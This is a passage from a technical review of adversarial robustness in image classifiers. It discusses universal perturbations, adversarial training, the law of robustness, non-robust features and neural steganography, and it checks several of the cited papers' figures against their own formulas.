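The ten CIFAR-10 classes can't each literally fill most of the space of images. Two classes can't both have probabilities above 0.9 for the same image, so the sets of images that exceed this threshold for each class can't overlap. On average, each set occupies at most a tenth of the volume.

### An ellipsoid in place of the set

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues replace the set with a filled ellipsoid of *k* dimensions, placed at a random centre in the *d*-dimensional space of images. A random image and the centre differ by a variance of 1/6 in each direction. The ellipsoid can't reduce the difference in the $d-k$ directions in which it has no width. In the other *k* directions, it can reduce the difference up to its own radius. The average squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is therefore approximately

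$$\frac{d-k}{6} + \max\left(0,\;\sqrt{\frac{k}{6}}-R\right)^2,$$

where $R$, the effective radius, is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's *k* radii.

For 3,072 inputs and a small *k*, the squared distance is about 500, close to the 512 between two random images. For *k* = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues give about 50, but their formula doesn't produce this value. They draw the radii evenly between 6 and 30, so $R$ is about 19.3, and the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. Calculating the nearest point on the ellipsoid directly gives about 52, which agrees with their value. The formula underestimates the squared distance because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A random image lies far outside the ellipsoid along its short axes, and the longer axes don't offset this.

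With the correction, the distance still falls greatly as dimension rises. But a squared distance of 52 is a distance of about 7.2, four times the length of the longest perturbation that the usual max-norm limit of 8/255 allows on these images. The model therefore doesn't explain why the perturbations that fool real networks are so small. Size matters as much as dimension. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but a random image is still about 21.6 away from it.

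### Robustness and dimension across 18 networks

If high dimension causes fragility, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy varied widely. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, while the average squared distance from noise to the set rose from near zero to about 600. Both trends also appeared on ImageNet.

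Samples from the more robust networks also looked more like real objects. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and its participation ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80. Samples from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy still looked like noise, and its ratios were between 1,397 and 3,016.

Part of the link between distance and dimension comes from the method itself, because a search that travels a short way keeps the spread of the starting noise, while one that travels far can lose it. The fixed threshold of 0.9 may also exaggerate the contrast between robust and ordinary networks. Robust networks give correctly classified test images an average probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more, so only unusually strong examples reach the threshold in a robust network, whereas typical ones reach it in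 an ordinary network.

The recognisable samples are harder to dismiss, since neither the noise nor the threshold would make an image look like a horse. They suggest that robust networks respond to structure that people also see. But even in the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of real photographs barely better than chance.

### Adversarial training and its price

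Most of the robust networks in these comparisons owe their robustness to adversarial training. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, training looks for the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right],$$

where $y$ is the correct label of the image $x$. For each batch of images, projected gradient descent first finds perturbations that raise the loss. The training step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With ten search steps per image, this takes about eleven times as many passes through the network as ordinary training.

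It also reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture:

| Images and limit | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
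| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. Using only exact matches raises the CIFAR-10 max-norm loss slightly, from 7.6 to 7.9 points, but lowers the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0. Part of the loss may arise because adversarial training discourages classifiers from using faint patterns that predict the label but that people can't see.

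Robust learning also seems to need more data. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that, in a simple model with normally distributed data, the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt d$. The current record for CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. The network with the best robust accuracy in an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench ranking was trained using 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Its accuracy is 73.71% under the 8/255 limit and 93.68% on clean images. A modified version called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel still lists it as the most robust, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

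Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the record network, also tested people on perturbed images that had fooled it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some perturbations within the limit change what the image appears to show. If so, perfect robust accuracy under this limit is the wrong target, but the gap of about 16 points between people and the best network would still be due to the network or its training.

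### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason why robust networks might have to be large. Consider a network $f$ with *p* adjustable weights and constants, trained on *n* examples with *d* input values each. Under their assumptions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

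A network generally needs about *n* parameters to fit *n* labels. At that size, the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant is about $\sqrt d$. To keep the constant from growing with *d*, the network needs about *nd* parameters.

The result assumes that the inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, show concentration of measure. It also assumes that the labels are noisy, meaning that the input doesn't fully determine them. Finally, it assumes that the network's training error is below the noise level, which requires memorising some of the noise.

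The main idea of the proof is a counting argument. Because of concentration of measure, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ varies by only about $L/\sqrt d$ between typical inputs. One such function, chosen in advance, has a probability of roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$ of fitting noticeably more of the noise in $n$ labels than expected by chance. A network with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

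The law sets no limit if the labels contain no noise or if training stops before the network fits the noise. It therefore can't explain the errors on the concentric spheres, where every label is certain. The Lipschitz constant also describes the network only where it is steepest, which may be far from any real image.

For CIFAR-10, *nd* is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Salvatore and colleagues' ordinary network is a WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36.5 million parameters, so the formula gives a lower limit of only about 2, ignoring the omitted constants. That network has a robust accuracy of 0%, yet Bunzel notes that many of the robust CIFAR-10 networks use the same architecture. A network may need to be large to be robust, but in this case the difference comes from training.

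## A single perturbation that outweighs the image in the network's response

If a network responds more strongly to a perturbation than to the image it is added to, the same perturbation should cause errors on almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found such perturbations for six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016). Similar perturbations exist for radio decoders.

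Their search starts with a blank pattern $v$ and works through a set of training photographs. If the pattern already changes the network's label for a photograph, the search goes on to the next one. Otherwise it computes the shortest extra change $\Delta v$ that would take the perturbed photograph across the decision boundary, and updates the pattern:

$$v \leftarrow \Pi(v+\Delta v).$$

As in projected gradient descent, $\Pi$ brings the result back within the size limit. The search keeps going through the photographs until the pattern changes enough of their labels.

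With 10,000 training photographs and a max-norm limit of 10/255, the patterns changed 77.8% to 93.7% of the labels on 50,000 new photographs. These fooling rates include changes to labels that were already wrong. The limit is two and a half times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, but the patterns are still hard to see. For GoogLeNet, a pattern made from only 500 training photographs, one for every two classes, changed more than 30% of the labels.

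Patterns computed for one network also worked on others. A pattern for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels given by each of the other five networks, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%. Changing the order of the training photographs produced patterns with almost nothing in common, so each network has many such patterns. This may be why retraining helped so little. After further training on images perturbed with ten patterns, a newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of one network's labels, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure didn't reduce the rate further.

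Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared a universal pattern with random noise, limiting each to a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of an average photograph's length. The pattern changed 85% of the labels, and the noise changed 10%. To change the labels of most photographs, noise would need a length of about 20,000. The smallest input-specific perturbation is about √*d* times smaller than that, so its length must be around 50. A universal pattern is therefore roughly 40 times as long as the smallest perturbation for a single image, but a tenth as long as random noise with a similar effect.

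The smallest perturbation for an image is perpendicular to the nearest part of the decision boundary. Across images, these perpendicular directions lie mostly in a subspace (all combinations of a limited set of directions) with far fewer dimensions than the image. If they were unrelated from one image to the next, no fixed pattern could do much better than noise. A random combination of the 100 most important directions, scaled to a length of 2,000, changed nearly 38% of the labels on new images. Shared directions therefore explain part of the effect, but not the full 85%.

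### Comparing the network's responses

Zhang and colleagues measured directly whether the perturbation outweighs the image. They gave a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded the logit vectors $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. They then calculated how closely $L_c$ followed each of the others, using the Pearson correlation:

$$r(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}.$$

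Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much two vectors' entries vary together, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a vector's entries. The correlation is 1 if one vector is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Suppose the logits for the image and the perturbation are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the network adds them. The sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16. Its correlation is 3/3.16 ≈ 0.95 with the perturbation's logits and 1/3.16 ≈ 0.32 with the image's. The image's contribution is unchanged, but it is only a third the size of the perturbation's.

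The squared correlations are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1. If the two responses are uncorrelated, this total is the share of the variation in $L_c$ that a weighted sum of them can explain. A total well below 1 would mean the combination produces something that neither input produces alone.

To check the method, Zhang and colleagues added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 random ImageNet pairs and had VGG19 classify the sums. In 445 pairs, the sum received the same label as one of the photographs, and in 96% of those pairs that photograph was the one with the higher correlation. In the other 555, the sum received a third label, which the correlations cannot predict.

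Random noise barely changes the logits. In the example that Zhang and colleagues plot, the logits for the original image and for the same image with noise added have a correlation of 0.91. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, which typically makes it about two and a half times as large as the biggest change the universal perturbations may make to any value.

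### Where the perturbation prevails

A universal perturbation can be targeted, pushing images towards one chosen label, or non-targeted, pushing them towards any wrong label. For a targeted perturbation, Zhang and colleagues found that the logits of the perturbed image were almost uncorrelated with those of the original image but highly correlated with those of the perturbation. They conclude that the perturbation supplies the features the network responds to, and that images "behave like noise" to it.

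The plots in the main paper show only one photograph, with VGG19 as the network and "sea lion" as the target. The *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds three photographs, each with a different network, and a second target, "fig", for the water tower. Each cell below gives the sum's correlation with the image, then with the added input.

| Added to the image | Lorikeet, VGG19 | Space shuttle, ResNet152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
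|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Universal, non-targeted | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Input-specific, targeted | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Input-specific, non-targeted | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

Universal perturbations dominate the network's response in all three cases, though non-targeted ones do so less than targeted ones. With a targeted perturbation, the network gives the chosen label a probability of at least 99.99%. Non-targeted perturbations suppress the response to the image without producing a clear alternative. The network labels the lorikeet a Yorkshire terrier with a probability of only 6%, and the other two wrong labels get 7% and 16%.

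Non-targeted input-specific perturbations change the label even though the correlation with the image stays at 0.94 or above, as high as with random noise. The lorikeet is classified as a macaw, the space shuttle as an airliner and the water tower as a beacon. The correlation covers all 1,000 logits, but the label depends only on the highest, so small changes among the logits of similar classes are enough to change it. Because many of the smallest harmful perturbations don't outweigh the image, that effect can't be the general explanation of fragility.

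For targeted input-specific perturbations, the squared correlations add up to only 0.31 to 0.51, compared with 0.80 to 0.91 for targeted universal ones. So at least half of the variation in the output seems to come from the interaction between image and perturbation. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' view that an input-specific perturbation forms the features of the target class only in combination with its image.

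The calculation is rough because it assumes that the separate responses are uncorrelated. Zhang and colleagues say this is always approximately true for independent inputs, but for the water tower with random noise the squares add up to 1.16, which is impossible for uncorrelated vectors.

The way the perturbations were searched for may also partly explain the contrast. The targeted input-specific perturbations reached the chosen label with probabilities of only 7% to 12%. If the size limits were the same, the input-specific search could have returned the universal perturbation for each image, which did far better. A more thorough search might have found input-specific perturbations that also outweigh the image in the network's response.

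The Pearson correlation may also distort the result because it gives extreme values a lot of weight, and a targeted search deliberately creates one at the target class. Suppose an image's 1,000 logits have a standard deviation of 2, and a perturbation raises one of them to 100 and leaves the others alone. The correlation with the original logits would fall from 1 to about 0.53. The measured values near zero and the results for non-targeted perturbations, which have no chosen class to raise, both suggest that many other logits changed as well.

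Some images keep their label when a universal perturbation is added. VGG19 gave a photograph of a pineapple its original label with a probability of 99.93% under the "sea lion" perturbation. The network's response to the sum had a correlation of 0.85 with its response to the photograph and 0.28 with its response to the perturbation. The photograph also kept its label when Zhang and colleagues added a picture of a jeep to it. Whether a universal perturbation works therefore depends partly on how strongly the network responds to the image.

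### How far images behave like noise

If photographs only act as noise, it should hardly matter which ones are used to compute a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed targeted perturbations from three other collections of photographs and tested them on ImageNet. Perturbations computed from ImageNet made VGG16 assign the chosen label to 75.0% of the images, averaged over eight target classes. Those from the other collections did so for 75.1%, 74.7% and 73.4%.

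This is good evidence for their view, but photographs aren't completely interchangeable. In a test with ten training photographs, ImageNet gave a targeted fooling rate of 66%, while Places365, a collection of scenes, gave less than 1%. The difference disappeared with 1,000 photographs.

Plain white images and pure random noise failed as substitutes for photographs in the search. Perturbations computed from them made VGG19 assign the target label to at most 0.1% of images. The network labeled the pattern computed from white images "sea lion" when given the pattern alone, but the pattern lost its effect when added to photographs. A universal perturbation has to withstand the particular kind of disturbance that photographs cause, so it has to be computed from photographs.

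The features in the pattern are also largely specific to one network. A "sea lion" perturbation computed for VGG16 changed 37% of ResNet152's answers, but ResNet152 classified only 0.01% of the images as sea lions. The closely related VGG19 got 83% of the answers wrong, but classified only 14% of the images as sea lions. This failure to transfer is more surprising because people can make out shapes like sea lions in some of the patterns.

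### Curved boundaries

A rival explanation is based on the shape of the decision boundary. With a flat boundary between two equally common classes, a fixed pattern can change at most about half of the labels, because it pushes images across the boundary in only one direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) also study classifiers with more classes in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. They assume that the smallest perturbation that changes the label has length 1 for every image, and that the directions perpendicular to the boundary lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace. They prove that some pattern of length on the order of √*m* then changes most labels if the attacker can choose whether to add or subtract it for each image.

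For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, *m* is at most 999, so √*m* is at most about 32, compared with about 388 for random noise on a 224 by 224 colour image. In deep networks, the perpendicular directions usually span more dimensions than there are classes. A flat boundary therefore can't fully explain why the universal perturbations are so small, or why one fixed pattern changes well over half of the labels without any choice of sign.

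Curvature can account for both. If an image is 1 unit away from a flat boundary, a perturbation parallel to the boundary never moves it across, however long the perturbation is. But if the boundary bends around the image in a circle of radius 10, the image is 9 units from the centre, and the same perturbation moves it across after √(100 − 81), or about 4.4 units, whether the attacker adds or subtracts it.

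If the boundary bends like this around most images, in most directions of the same *m*-dimensional subspace, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that a universal perturbation exists with a length of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature, or one divided by the radius of the circle. Random vectors from the subspace should then work without any further search.

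They tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. From 100 training images, they calculated the directions in which the boundary curved most on average. Random combinations of a few of these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images. Ordinary random noise would need to be five times as long to change most labels. Combinations of the directions perpendicular to the boundary were less effective. The boundary was almost flat in most other directions, which may explain why a network can look nearly linear under random changes and still have strongly curved directions that an attacker can use.

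Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, investigated what the network uses these directions for. For each class, they found the directions in which the boundary was most curved and moved images along them. On CIFAR-10, for example, a faint diamond pattern made a network label a deer, or almost any other image, a frog. The "frog" score rose whether they added or subtracted the pattern. It followed nearly the same curve for every image, only shifted up or down. In symbols,

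$$F(x)\approx G(x_v)+H(x_\perp),$$

where $x_v$ is the amount of the pattern $v$ in the image and $x_\perp$ is the rest of the image.

This is close to the toy case in which the network adds two logit vectors, so the two accounts are more compatible than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They point out that their search uses no information about curvature. It also loses much less of its effectiveness than the 2016 procedure when the original training photographs aren't available. On GoogLeNet, perturbations computed from substitute photographs changed about 77% of the labels, compared with 28% for the 2016 procedure. But a search can find curved directions without calculating curvature. The 2016 procedure doesn't calculate it either, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the resulting patterns lay in strongly curved directions. A direct test would be to measure the curvature along Zhang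 and colleagues' perturbations, or to subtract the perturbations instead of adding them.

Jetley and colleagues also kept only the images' components in the most curved directions. In many cases, the networks needed only a small number of these directions to classify the images nearly as well as the full ones. Input-specific perturbations lay largely in the same directions, so the networks were vulnerable in the directions they used to recognise objects.

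Discarding some of those directions therefore protects the network less than it seems to. Jetley and colleagues shrank images from 227 to 200 pixels across and enlarged them again. AlexNet's accuracy fell only from 57.8% to 55.8%, while the share of input-specific perturbations that succeeded fell from 100% to 33%. Making the perturbations ten times as long, still only 2% of an average image's length, raised that share to 98%.

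Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to such directions must reduce its accuracy. That is plausible for a network that has already had ordinary training, but a network that learned to use other directions might still be accurate. Adversarially trained networks keep most of their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace fragility to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is well above zero on average. As Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, explains, what matters under attack is its robust usefulness:

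$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right].$$

Here, inf is the lowest value that any permitted perturbation can produce. A useful feature is non-robust if this average is no longer positive, as with the faint signal in the logistic regression example.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful non-robust features. They perturbed training images until an ordinary network gave each one a chosen new label, then relabelled the images to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images performed well on ordinary test images with correct labels. In one version, the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class, so relying on them would have reduced test accuracy. The new network must have learned from the faint changes, which had something in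 common with real cats.

The result may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. The architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were also more susceptible to perturbations computed for ResNet-50, as we'd expect if they pick up the same non-robust features.

Critics suggested a simpler mechanism for part of the result, in which the new network amplifies faint traces of robust features in the perturbations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. That leaves most of the accuracy unexplained by these traces, but the estimate is a lower bound. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that he attributes to aberrations in the classifier, with no basis in the data.

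The two kinds can coexist. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues grant that a network needn't learn every useful non-robust feature, and that only certain architectures may be able to learn the problematic ones. They add that changing only the training images can make an ordinarily trained network more robust, so the data must play some part. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms the relabelling result and the gain in robustness, and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

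Universal perturbations fit neither explanation completely. If the "sea lion" pattern consisted of features that real sea lions share, other networks trained on the same photographs should often answer "sea lion" too, and they hardly ever do. But the pattern changes many of their answers, so the networks must share some sensitive directions. Another explanation, based on spatial frequency, links these patterns to networks that read hidden messages.

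Zhang and colleagues partly disagree with Ilyas and colleagues because, in their results, an input-specific perturbation on its own doesn't produce the logits of the target class. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a non-robust feature can be any function of the whole input and so may appear only when the image and the perturbation are combined.

### Newer networks

Nearly all of these measurements come from convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole image, are somewhat harder to fool. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) computed patterns with a max-norm limit of 10/255 that changed between 83% and 93% of the labels given by three transformers. The rates were 95% and 96% for two convolutional networks similar in size to the smaller transformers. Patterns made for convolutional networks changed at most 32% of the transformers' labels,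 while those made for transformers changed between 22% and 57% of the convolutional networks' labels. Patterns made for one transformer changed at most 37% of another's labels. Sensitive directions therefore seem to depend on the architecture as well as the data.

Ye and colleagues connect universal perturbations with neural collapse, the tendency late in training for the last hidden layer to give almost the same output for all images of a class. When these outputs differ so little, a perturbation that moves one of them is likely to move the others too. Ye and colleagues search for a perturbation that turns the layer's output as far as possible from its original direction, and the outputs for the perturbed images concentrate around a new direction. This could explain why universal perturbations send images from many classes to the same few labels, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed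 in 2016.

Better searches have also reduced the number of images an attacker needs. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) used 500 training images to find a pattern that changed 96% of AlexNet's labels, compared with 49% for the 2016 procedure. The same pattern changed 34% of ResNet152's labels, compared with 14% for the pattern from the 2016 procedure.

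*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested universal perturbations on CLIP, a network that matches images to text. Many of the patterns looked like buildings to people, but CLIP's wrong answers often had nothing to do with buildings and varied widely on CIFAR and ImageNet images. What people see in a pattern is therefore a poor guide to the features a network detects in it. Because the answers varied, the underlying image may also be more than noise and still affect which mistake CLIP makes.

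## Networks that read messages hidden in images

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary-looking picture, called the cover, so that only the recipient knows the message is there. Watermarking hides a short mark, such as an owner's identity, that should survive later changes to the picture. In both cases, two copies of a photograph may look the same but carry different messages, so the decoder is deliberately sensitive to differences that people can't see. But it should ignore the photograph itself and, in the case of a watermark, any later processing.

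### HiDDeN

In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained one network to hide messages in images and another to read them. They got the idea from adversarial examples, reasoning that if an invisible change can make a classifier give the wrong label, a similar change should be able to carry useful information.

In their watermarking experiments, the encoder takes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and a message of 30 bits. It copies the whole message to every position in the image, so its convolutional layers can write any part of the message anywhere. A noise layer then distorts the encoded image, for example by blurring it, cropping it or simulating JPEG compression. The decoder passes the distorted image through eight convolutional layers, averages the result over all positions, and uses a linear layer to turn the averages into 30 numbers. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 gives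 the decoded message. A third network, the adversary, learns to distinguish encoded images from unmodified ones.

The encoder and decoder train together to minimise

$$\frac{\|M-\hat M\|_2^2}{k} \;+\; \lambda_I\,\frac{\|I-I'\|_2^2}{d} \;+\; \lambda_G\,\log\big(1-A(I')\big).$$

Here $M$ is the $k$-bit message, $\hat M$ the decoder's estimate, $I$ the cover, $I'$ the encoded image, and $A(I')$ the adversary's estimate of the probability that the image contains no message. The first term rewards correct decoding, the second keeps the change to the cover small, and the third makes that change hard to detect. The weights $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_G$ were 0.7 and 0.001.

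A version that hid 52 bits in each grey patch of 16 by 16 pixels got fewer than 1 bit in 100,000 wrong when it was trained and tested without distortion. When the watermarking network was trained without distortion, its bit error rate after cropping or JPEG compression was 50%, no better than guessing. Training with simulated compression reduced the error rate under real JPEG compression to 15%. Under cropout, which keeps a random square of the encoded image and replaces the rest with the original cover, a network trained for that distortion got 3% of the bits wrong, and one trained on all the distortions got 6% wrong.

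This robustness required a stronger signal. The typical change to the brightness values, converted from decibels, was about 0.6% of the pixel range for the network trained without distortion and about 3.1% for one trained with simulated JPEG compression. *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a general trade-off between how much a method can hide, how hard the message is to detect, and how well it survives distortion.

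The hidden signal is still tiny. If pixel values are typically 0.5, the change made by the network trained without distortion has a norm about 1% of the image's. The decoder's output should depend entirely on this change.

### Fitting the image to a fixed decoder

Fixed-network steganography uses a decoder whose weights never change and has no encoder network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Fixed Neural Network Steganography*, describe how the sender instead adjusts the image until the decoder outputs the message. In its simplest form, the search looks for the perturbation that solves

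$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(D(x+\delta),\,M\big)+\beta\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $L$ measures the difference between its output and the message $M$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. This is the usual search for a targeted adversarial perturbation, with the message in place of a wrong label.

The decoder doesn't need training. If the sender and receiver agree on an architecture and a random seed, each can generate the same random weights. Li, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Cover-separable Fixed Neural Network Steganography via Deep Generative Models*, used such a decoder to hide 256 by 256 pixel colour pictures in 512 by 512 pixel images. The search for a perturbation could adjust 786,432 input values to match 196,608 target output values. The theorems on random weights concern the sign of a single output, but here a small perturbation makes a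 random network output a chosen picture.

Their method also removes the cover from the decoder's input. The cover is an AI-generated image that the receiver can regenerate from a shared key and subtract, leaving only the perturbation. The perturbations were typically 0.8% of the pixel range. Two earlier methods, which left the cover in place, needed changes of about 7% to 8% and recovered the hidden pictures less accurately. The three methods' searches also differed, so removing the cover may not explain the whole gap.

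A single perturbation could even make four random decoders output four different pictures, but it had to be larger, about 1.9% of the range, and the recovered pictures were noisier. Independent random networks therefore respond to patterns different enough that one image can control each network's output separately.

Such faint messages are easy to lose. After mild JPEG compression, the typical error in the recovered pictures was about 25% of the pixel range. Li and colleagues then included compression in the search, which reduced the error to about 3.5% but made the perturbation seven times as large. Even rounding pixel values to 8 bits can flip some of the decoder's outputs, so Luo and colleagues round the image repeatedly during their search.

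### A linear decoder for hidden pictures

The decoders described so far are nonlinear, but a linear decoder can also read a hidden picture. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) built a "steganogram decoder" that consists of a single linear layer. It returns ordinary photographs almost unchanged but turns specially prepared ones into completely different pictures.

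They started with the identity, a layer that outputs exactly what it receives. They then found the principal directions of the CIFAR-10 photographs and ordered them from the direction in which the photographs vary most to the one in which they vary least. If $x_i$ is an image's component along direction $i$, the modified layer outputs

$$y_i = x_i + K_i\,x_{d+1-i}\quad\text{for } i\le r, \qquad y_i = x_i\quad\text{otherwise.}$$

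The layer multiplies the component along the flattest direction by $K_1$ and adds it to the component along the most variable one, then does the same with the next pair, up to $r$ pairs. $K_1$ was 450, and each later factor $K_i$ was smaller, in proportion to how much the photographs vary along direction $i$. An ordinary photograph has almost no component along the flat directions, so the layer barely changes it.

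To hide a target picture with components $t_i$, the sender replaces $x_{d+1-i}$ with $(t_i-x_i)/K_i$. Suppose the cover has a component of 3 along the most variable direction and the target has −6. The sender writes −9/450 = −0.02 into the flattest direction, and the decoder outputs 3 + 450 × (−0.02) = −6.

With 1,024 pairs, the decoded picture was indistinguishable from the target. If the cover and target are unrelated, the formula gives a perturbation about a tenth as long as the typical variation of photographs along the direction in which they vary most. This is the tilting that Tanay and Griffin had described for classifiers, applied to a layer that outputs an image. Tanay and colleagues call Goodfellow's phrase "accidental steganography" a fairly accurate description of it.

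Tanay and colleagues set the weights in this example by hand, so it doesn't prove that training produces such decoders. They therefore also trained deep convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-10. They added a faint fixed pattern, made from the flattest directions, to some of the training images and gave those images an extra label. The networks learned to give that label whenever the pattern was present, even when only 0.1% of the training images contained it. When half of the training images contained it, accuracy on clean images was 94.9%, only slightly below the 95.2% of an ordinary network. Training can therefore make a deep network respond to a flat direction if the pattern predicts a label.

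### Why fine patterns can govern the response

In photographs, the flat directions mostly correspond to fine patterns. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe smooth changes, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so most of a photograph's strength is at low frequencies.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, argue that this explains both hidden messages and universal perturbations. They studied a hiding network whose encoder turns a secret picture into a perturbation without receiving the cover image, so the sender can add the perturbation to any photograph. The learned perturbations consisted mainly of high frequencies.

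To find out why, they replaced the encoder with a rule that divides the secret picture by 10, and trained only the decoder. The decoder learned to amplify the faint picture when it received that picture alone, but failed when the picture was added to a photograph. So fading the secret isn't enough, because the decoder can't separate one natural picture from another. A secret written in high frequencies is easier to separate, since the photograph has little high-frequency content to interfere with it.

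As expected, the error depended on the type of cover. On a scale from 0 to 255, the average error in a recovered natural picture was 1.85 with single-colour covers, 3.52 with photographs and 98.33 with random noise. The noise has strong high frequencies, which would mask the message, but it is also unlike the photographs used as covers, so the error with noise doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

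A weak perturbation can dominate the output if the decoder is much more sensitive to fine patterns than to smooth ones. Suppose a photograph has a strength of 100 in smooth patterns and 1 in fine ones, and a perturbation has a strength of 3, all in fine patterns. If the decoder multiplies smooth patterns by 0.01 and fine ones by 1, the photograph contributes 1 from each kind of pattern and the perturbation contributes 3. The perturbation therefore contributes more to the output than the photograph does, although it is only 3% as strong in the input.

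A hiding decoder learns such weights because it has to ignore the cover image. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained to do this, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether they also respond more strongly to fine patterns. They took one band of frequencies from a picture, scaled it to a fixed size and added it to a photograph. The higher the frequencies in the band, the more the network's output for the combined image resembled its output for the band alone.

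They also made hybrid images by combining the lowest frequencies of one ImageNet photograph with the higher frequencies of another. People mostly see the first photograph in such an image. At the cut-off most favourable to the low frequencies, VGG19 classified 16.1% of images correctly from the low frequencies alone and 23.1% from the higher frequencies alone. Its classification of the hybrids matched the low-frequency photograph only 0.9% of the time and the other photograph 16.0% of the time. The low frequencies therefore lost almost all their influence when combined with another photograph's higher frequencies.

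In this test, the low-frequency part of a 224 by 224 pixel image contains only about 1% of the components, so the "high-frequency" part also includes many medium frequencies. The hybrids show that the network relies on image content finer than the coarsest layout, but they don't establish that it prefers pixel-level detail.

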